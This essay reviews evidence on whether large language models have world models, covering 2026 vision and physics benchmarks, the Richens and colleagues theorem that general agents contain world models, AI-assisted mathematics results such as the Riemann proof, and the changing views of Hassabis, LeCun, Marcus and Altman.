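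Written reasoning may help for the same reason. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found that models often can't use a structure they have learned from their input. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 did better than models with public parameters, possibly because they could reason about the structure in words before answering. If so, part of a current model's representation of the world may be in the text it writes as it works, and a probe that examines only its internal activations could miss it.

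The games are still much tidier than a kitchen, with discrete turns, few rules and a state that the player sees exactly.

### Seeing and physics

A planner needs to know the present state before it can predict the next one. If a model places a glass in the middle of the table when it is on the edge, its predictions about the glass can be wrong even if its physics is perfect. Much of the current evidence suggests that models go wrong in identifying the present state.

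*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows several mugs of coffee and asks how many in the foreground have no steam. The researchers, who work at Google, grouped the questions into 136 families of four close variants and asked each question repeatedly. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% when a model had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest by this measure, with 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

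Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting the models reason for longer helped far less with these errors than with errors on questions about text and symbols, presumably because more reasoning does little to correct a perceptual mistake such as miscounting objects.

The exam supports only part of Hassabis's premise. Only 16 of the 544 questions test common sense about physical objects, so the exam measures visual perception more than understanding of physics. The researchers also chose starting questions that at least one of five models from spring 2026 had got wrong, which makes failures more common than in ordinary use. Even so, a robot that misjudges a simple scene once in every twenty or thirty looks would need close supervision.

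Other vision tests have found similar results. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports consistent weaknesses in current models on 2,876 visual questions that people find easy. In *StateSight* (2026), models had to reconstruct a spatial arrangement from an image, and their most common error was misreading the image, followed by faulty reasoning.

The gap between language models and ordinary people on text-only tests has largely closed. SimpleBench is a set of more than 200 trick questions and puzzles about space, time and social situations. Its creators once wrote that people outperformed every model, but they have since crossed that out. In the old comparison, nine human volunteers scored 83.7% and Anthropic's Claude Fable scored 81.9%.

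Results on physics are uneven. *CaveBench* (2026) tests whether models can infer physical explanations from observations in mechanics, heat, electromagnetism, sound and light. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol got full marks on five of the benchmark's twenty measures and zero on two. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 scored above zero on three, and its successor, Sonnet 5.5, on ten. Because results can change this much from one model to the next, they are a poor basis for claims about what LLMs can never do.

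Researchers have also started to test the video generators that Hassabis regards as a stepping stone, by changing a scene and examining how the output changes. *PhysResponse* (2026) uses controlled interventions of this kind, and *Principia* (2026) tests physical relationships. A falling glass shows why such tests are useful. Ignoring air resistance, a glass dropped from four times the height should take twice as long to land. A generator that has learned gravity should get that ratio right, whereas one that has only learned what falling looks like may show both glasses landing after about the same time. The number of new tests in late 2026 suggests that researchers don't regard accurate physics in video as a solved problem.

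### How much of the premise survives

The premise has also become harder to state, because "large language model" now refers to systems trained on images and with reinforcement learning as well as on text. An argument about what text leaves out may therefore be correct and still not settle what such a model has learned.

If the premise means that LLMs contain no world models, it is false. Next-token training gave the Othello network a usable internal representation of the board, and current systems can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. LeCun's complaint that agents can't predict the consequences of their actions is too strong for worlds like these. Marcus usually asks for *robust* world models, and his criticism is better supported, since an LLM that loses track of a grid after a few dozen events doesn't have a robust model of it, at least when it works without tools.

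Hassabis's version holds up best if "lack" means having too little rather than none. Current models have partial world models, which are often good enough for text, code and simple games. But they misread ordinary scenes too often, and their grasp of physics varies too much between problems, for a robot to rely on them when deciding whether to push the glass.

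## Does general intelligence need a world model, and can scaling supply one?

People who reacted to Hassabis's remarks mostly took the same argument from them:

1. AGI needs a world model.
2. LLMs lack an adequate one.
3. Scaling existing methods will not supply it.

If all three claims are true, LLMs alone will not reach AGI.

Hassabis accepts that AGI needs a world model and that LLMs lack an adequate one, but he is undecided about whether scaling can supply it. He told Kantrowitz that world models would be "essential" for AGI, but that scaling might be enough. In the Stebbings interview that Versolexis transcribed, he gave even odds that something was missing and named world models, continual learning and memory as possibilities. Because world models were only one of these, he presumably gives less than even odds that scaling will fail to produce one.

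LeCun holds all three claims firmly. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), he thinks models that generate text token by token lack world models in principle, in which case no amount of scaling would help. Marcus holds all three too, and Belle and Marcus explicitly argue against the hypothesis that "scaling is all you need". Others in the industry seem to reject the argument. OpenAI cut back its research on world models in 2026, which suggests that its leaders expect GPT models to acquire most of what they need. According to Fortune, Amodei told an audience at Davos that AI would reach "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two years, which leaves little time to find something that current models lack.

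The argument works only if "world model" means the same thing throughout. Current LLMs have partial world models that are good enough for some purposes but not others, so the claim that AGI needs one is not much use without some idea of how good it has to be. A theorem from Hassabis's laboratory partly answers that question.

### The theorem of Richens and colleagues

The idea that intelligence needs an internal model is older than computers that could test it. *Agentic Large Language Models* traces it to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry a small-scale model of reality in their heads. Five years later, Edward Tolman showed that rats that had learned a maze could take shortcuts they had never walked. The roboticist Rodney Brooks took the opposite view in 1991, arguing that the world is its own best model, so a machine can keep looking and reacting without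 storing a description of its surroundings.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent is good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals, an outsider can work out a transition model of its environment from its choices alone. This model gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s.

The proof assumes a simple environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions and fixed rules, where the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the whole state and never chooses actions at random. Its goals are sequences of smaller goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between such sequences. A goal's depth, n, is the number of smaller goals in its longest sequence.

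The agent's failure rate, δ, measures how far it may fall short of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.2, the agent has to achieve every goal up to depth n at least 80% as often as the best possible agent would. For a goal the best possible agent would achieve half the time, that means at least 40% of the time. The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent was built or trained.

### A worked case

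Suppose a robot is pushing a plastic cup. A glass that shatters wouldn't work as an example, because every state is assumed to be reachable from every other. A certain push sends the cup off the table 30% of the time. An outsider doesn't know this figure and wants to get it from the robot.

The outsider gives the robot a goal that involves ten pushes, with the robot putting the cup back whenever it falls. If the robot's first move is to the left, it succeeds if the cup falls at most k times. If its first move is to the right, it succeeds if the cup falls more than k times. The outsider asks what the robot would do for each value of k:

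| k | Chance of at most k falls | Chance of more than k falls | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% | Right |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Right |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Left |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Left |

The best possible robot switches from right to left when k reaches 3. Three falls in ten pushes is 30%, the hidden probability. The outsider needs only the first move in each case, so the robot never has to push the cup. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives the whole transition model.

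A worse robot gives the outsider a rougher estimate. If δ is 0.2, the robot may choose the worse bet only when that bet's chance of winning is at least 80% of the better one's. No row meets that condition, so the robot still switches at 3. If δ is 0.5, the robot could choose either bet when k is 2 or 3, and the outsider's estimate could be anything from 20% to 40%.

Richens and colleagues proved a general limit on the error, where P is the true probability and P̂ is the estimate:

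|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Ten pushes make a goal of depth 21, because each push takes two steps and the first move adds one. If the robot is perfect and the cup falls 30% of the time, the formula limits the error to about 14 percentage points. A thousand pushes lower that limit to 1.4 points. Even with a robot that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one, a thousand pushes would give the probability to within 5 points. So an agent that succeeds with any reliability at very long goals must have accurate information about its world.

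The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If the cup fell once in a thousand pushes, the permitted error over ten pushes would be about one percentage point, which is ten times the probability itself. An agent can therefore be quite capable and still badly misjudge how likely a rare accident is.

Richens and colleagues also proved that the result doesn't hold for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Such an agent can do perfectly well by knowing that a gentle push is safer than a hard one, without knowing how often either push would knock the cup off the table.

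They then tried the method on agents trained in a small random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents broke the theorem's assumptions because, at every depth, they failed completely at some goals. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they improved at the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on the strictest version of its assumptions, at least in an environment this small.

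In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) removed two of those assumptions. His result covers agents that sometimes choose at random, provided δ is below one half. Above that limit, an agent could toss a coin between the two bets every time and still do well enough, so its choices would reveal nothing. He also covered agents that can't see the whole state. He calls this result somewhat counterintuitive, since it applies even if every state looks the same to the agent. It holds because the goals still refer to what really happens to the cup, so the agent needs the right odds from somewhere. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it might not need to know the underlying world.

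### What the theorem means for language models

The theorem supports the claim that AGI needs a world model, but less strongly than it seems to. The goals in the proof are questions about odds, and an agent that can answer every such question well must know the odds. Applying the theorem to AGI assumes that a general agent could do this, but people mostly can't. Someone who has cleared tables for twenty years probably couldn't say whether a push sends a cup over the edge 30% or 35% of the time. If people count as generally intelligent, then a fairly rough world model is enough for general intelligence, and the theorem doesn't specify how rough it can be.

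The conference proceedings title the paper *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), with "need" in place of "contain", but "contain" describes the result better. The proof shows that the information is present in the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues say it doesn't show that the agent uses that information to plan. It also doesn't show that the agent needs a separate component for the purpose, or training on video.

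The theorem is hard to use against LLMs because it applies to any architecture, including an agent built on an LLM. If such an agent became good enough at long tasks in some environment, it would contain a model of that environment, even if nobody had set out to give it one. A critic would therefore have to show that LLM agents can't become that capable, which the theorem doesn't show.

Supporters of LLMs can't use the work of Richens and colleagues to dismiss world models either. Richens and colleagues conclude that nobody can avoid the difficulty of learning a world model, and they take this as a reason to build systems with explicit ones, as LeCun proposes. An explicit model is also easier to inspect and update. According to *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), the partial world models of current LLM agents are usually spread across prompts, parameters, databases, tools and the code that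 controls the agent, which makes both tasks hard.

Some researchers have combined the two approaches. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model trained to simulate the digital environments that agents work in, and reports substantial gains on several tests of agents. Existing methods supplied a world model in this case, but it models software, which doesn't require predicting the motion of physical objects in time to act.

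### Breakthroughs in mathematics

The Times of India made the boldest claim about what LLMs can't do, writing that they "can't achieve true scientific breakthroughs" because they have no world model, according to TelecomLive's copy of the story. AI systems then produced notable results in mathematics that year, several of which De Toffoli and Duede list in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. In May, AI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by Erdős. Four months later, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow.

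On 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds more results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, finding a solution even slightly better than those from standard methods is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computing. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years on the conjecture, found an entirely new construction in the proof.

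The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is even more famous. It states that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line, and it has important consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. In August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of its model Claude had tried to prove the hypothesis and failed, but had proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line, up from the previous 41.6%. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof that he had found with Claude.

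Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that the proof was 17.4 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. His title mocks "stochastic parrots", a dismissive name for LLMs from 2021. At dinner the night before, someone had asked him whether such a proof was still several years away, and he had said that nobody should be sure of such things any more. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library verified the proof.

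If mathematics counts as science, the newspaper's claim is false. Its explanation is wrong too, because any gaps in these models' understanding of the physical world did not stop them.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, objected that people were giving the AI too much of the credit. He called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but stressed that Alpöge had guided the work for months. In Marcus's view, current AI could not have done it alone, and AGI would not have needed a mathematician to lead it. Alpöge's guidance clearly mattered, but by his own account, which Mowshowitz discusses, Claude was well ahead of him by the end. Marcus's point also applies less well to the October results, since it's hard to see how exceptional mathematicians could have spent months on each of hundreds of proofs.

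De Toffoli and Duede object instead that the word "proof" should be reserved for arguments that people can share and understand and that give them insight. By that definition, a text of 17 million lines that no one has read isn't a proof. But Lean's check establishes that the theorem is true, whatever one calls the text. The objection is stronger against the word "breakthrough", because people usually expect a breakthrough to show them why something is true. Marcus also complained that the proof would fill 250,000 pages and that no one had yet drawn general lessons from it. That began to change within days, when a 76,000-line version appeared on 25 November, according to the mathematician Michael Rubinstein.

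### New theories and new conjectures

In January, Hassabis set a higher standard than the Times of India did, since he wanted an AGI to come up with breakthrough conjectures and new theories. The results of 2026 don't meet this standard, because in each case the AI received a precise question that experts already knew was important. Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis, Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002, and people put the Navier–Stokes problem on a list of prize problems in 2000.

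Still, solving a problem can involve inventing a theory. General relativity began as an attempt to make gravity consistent with special relativity, and mathematicians often have to invent new concepts to settle an old question. Those concepts can matter more than the answer. If other researchers find the new construction in the Unique Games proof useful elsewhere, it will start to look like the kind of invention Hassabis had in mind, but nobody can judge that a few weeks after publication.

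His standard also has little to do with world models, since a better model of physics wouldn't obviously help anyone find the right conjecture. Even if AI produced no new theories for years, that wouldn't show whether scaling can produce a world model.

### Whether these systems are language models "alone"

Marcus could also say that the mathematical systems don't show what LLMs can do alone, because a symbolic program checked their work. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) complained that OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about its method. Nobody outside the company knew how often the system failed, or whether it wrote each proof in one attempt and then checked it in Lean, or went back and forth between writing and checking. He wrote that it "could be a legitimate step toward AGI", or just a clever use of Lean and artificial training data with no value outside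 mathematics.

The details he asked for matter. If Lean only checked finished proofs, the model found them without Lean's help, and it seems fair to credit an LLM. If the model submitted drafts and corrected them using Lean's error messages, the proofs came from the LLM and Lean together. A company can also use Lean during training, by rewarding the model for every proof that passes, in which case Lean helps shape the model but doesn't have to be running when the model is used.

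These differences matter much more to whether the systems are neurosymbolic than to the claim about scaling, which is about existing methods. Researchers were already using reinforcement learning and Lean before January 2026, so progress from applying more of both counts in favour of scaling. However, the companies have not described their unreleased models in enough detail for outsiders to rule out a new architecture or training method. If they used one, the results would be partly due to the kind of new idea that Hassabis expected AGI to need.

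The claim that LLMs alone will not reach AGI also risks being true by definition. If a system no longer counts as an LLM "alone" once it uses reinforcement learning, images or software tools, then the claim is certainly true, because no leading company is still trying to build AGI that way.

### What mathematics doesn't test

A language model's success at mathematics is good evidence that it can reason, but poor evidence that it understands the physical world. For example, a model that proves a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, may still be unable to tell when the water in a tilted glass will spill. The proof only requires working out what follows from the equations, while a robot has to judge the tilt of the glass from a camera image and act before the water moves.

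A model that writes proofs in Lean also needs a world model less than a robot does, because Lean returns the exact result of each step and the model can undo a bad step without harm. Brooks's advice to use the world as its own model works very well under these conditions, but badly for a robot that has to break a glass to learn what pushing it does.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, argued in a post that Mowshowitz quotes that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything people can test conclusively. Physical predictions are testable in principle, since a camera can record whether the glass fell. But the tests are slow, and a simulator can replace them only if its physics is accurate. Yudkowsky's argument therefore gives some reason to expect scaling to improve physical understanding, though probably later and with more effort than in mathematics.

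Hassabis has suggested another way existing methods could help. In a conversation at Stanford in May, which McDowell (2026) published, he said that the main scientific surprise of the past 15 years had been how much models could learn from language without acting in the world. One of his explanations was that people who rate a model's answers during training know the physical world from experience. When they reject a physically absurd answer, a little of that experience gets into the model. He called this "very low bandwidth". A rater can reject the claim that a wet glass is easy to grip, but a yes or no doesn't convey how tightly to hold it.

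His remarks to Stebbings about scaling were also mixed. He said the returns were "still very substantial" but smaller than at the start, and that it was becoming harder to get the same gains from the same ideas. He concluded that laboratories able to invent new algorithms would have a growing advantage. This is a reasonable inference from diminishing returns, but it is also what one would expect the head of a laboratory proud of its inventions to say. His remarks do not show that scaling will stop before models understand physics well enough.

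### How the speakers' views moved

In the months after Davos, Hassabis became more confident about when AGI would arrive. He told Stebbings that there was "a very good chance" of AGI within five years. In May he told Axios that he still broadly expected it around 2030 but now considered 2029 possible, and at Stanford he gave 2030, plus or minus a year. He mainly cited agents, which had become useful in people's work sooner than he expected.

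Hassabis still held his view of the physical world and repeated it in June. His 2030 forecast is compatible with one or two missing breakthroughs if he expects them soon. He told Stebbings that AGI would be "built on top of these foundation models", and gave Google's own world models as an example of this. In his view, a breakthrough in world models would extend LLMs rather than replace them.

Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* interpreted the August reorganisation, in which Hassabis changed jobs, as a sign that Google's leaders thought AGI was within reach, and reported that he would focus on its future. The move is weak evidence of that, because Google was also behind its competitors and losing researchers at the time, which could have prompted the change. It doesn't show whether he had changed his mind about scaling.

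LeCun changed his position on LLMs the least. In April he was still dismissing them as a route to human-level intelligence, and in May he said he expected a general training method for his own alternative within eighteen months. If LLM agents learned to plan reliably in the physical world before then, that would weaken his view, but their success in mathematics doesn't, since he has long said that LLMs do well with symbols.

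Marcus changed his tone more than his position. In 2025 he wrote that pure scaling had failed, and in October 2026 he conceded that OpenAI's mathematical system might be a real step towards AGI. In November he praised the Riemann proof but insisted that AGI had not arrived. He can keep his position on scaling because the systems used Lean, but he then has to accept that the large companies are already building the hybrids he recommends.

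Altman's statements are the hardest to reconcile. In March he bet that researchers would find a much better architecture than the transformer. Marcus called this a retreat from Altman's claim, fourteen months earlier, that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. By July, according to Axios, Altman was saying on a podcast that "We are now, like, in the singularity", which Axios defines as the moment when machines begin to speed up their own development.

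The two remarks fit together if Altman expects AI to help find the new architecture, as he suggested in March. By August, according to Axios, leading models were starting to automate parts of AI research, although people still chose the goals and checked the results. Hassabis had called the progress so far "soft self-improvement", meaning that coding agents make engineers more productive. If this progress goes much further, scaled-up LLMs could discover a method that gives AI a good model of the physical world. That would prove Marcus and LeCun right that existing methods weren't enough, while justifying Altman's decision to keep scaling them.
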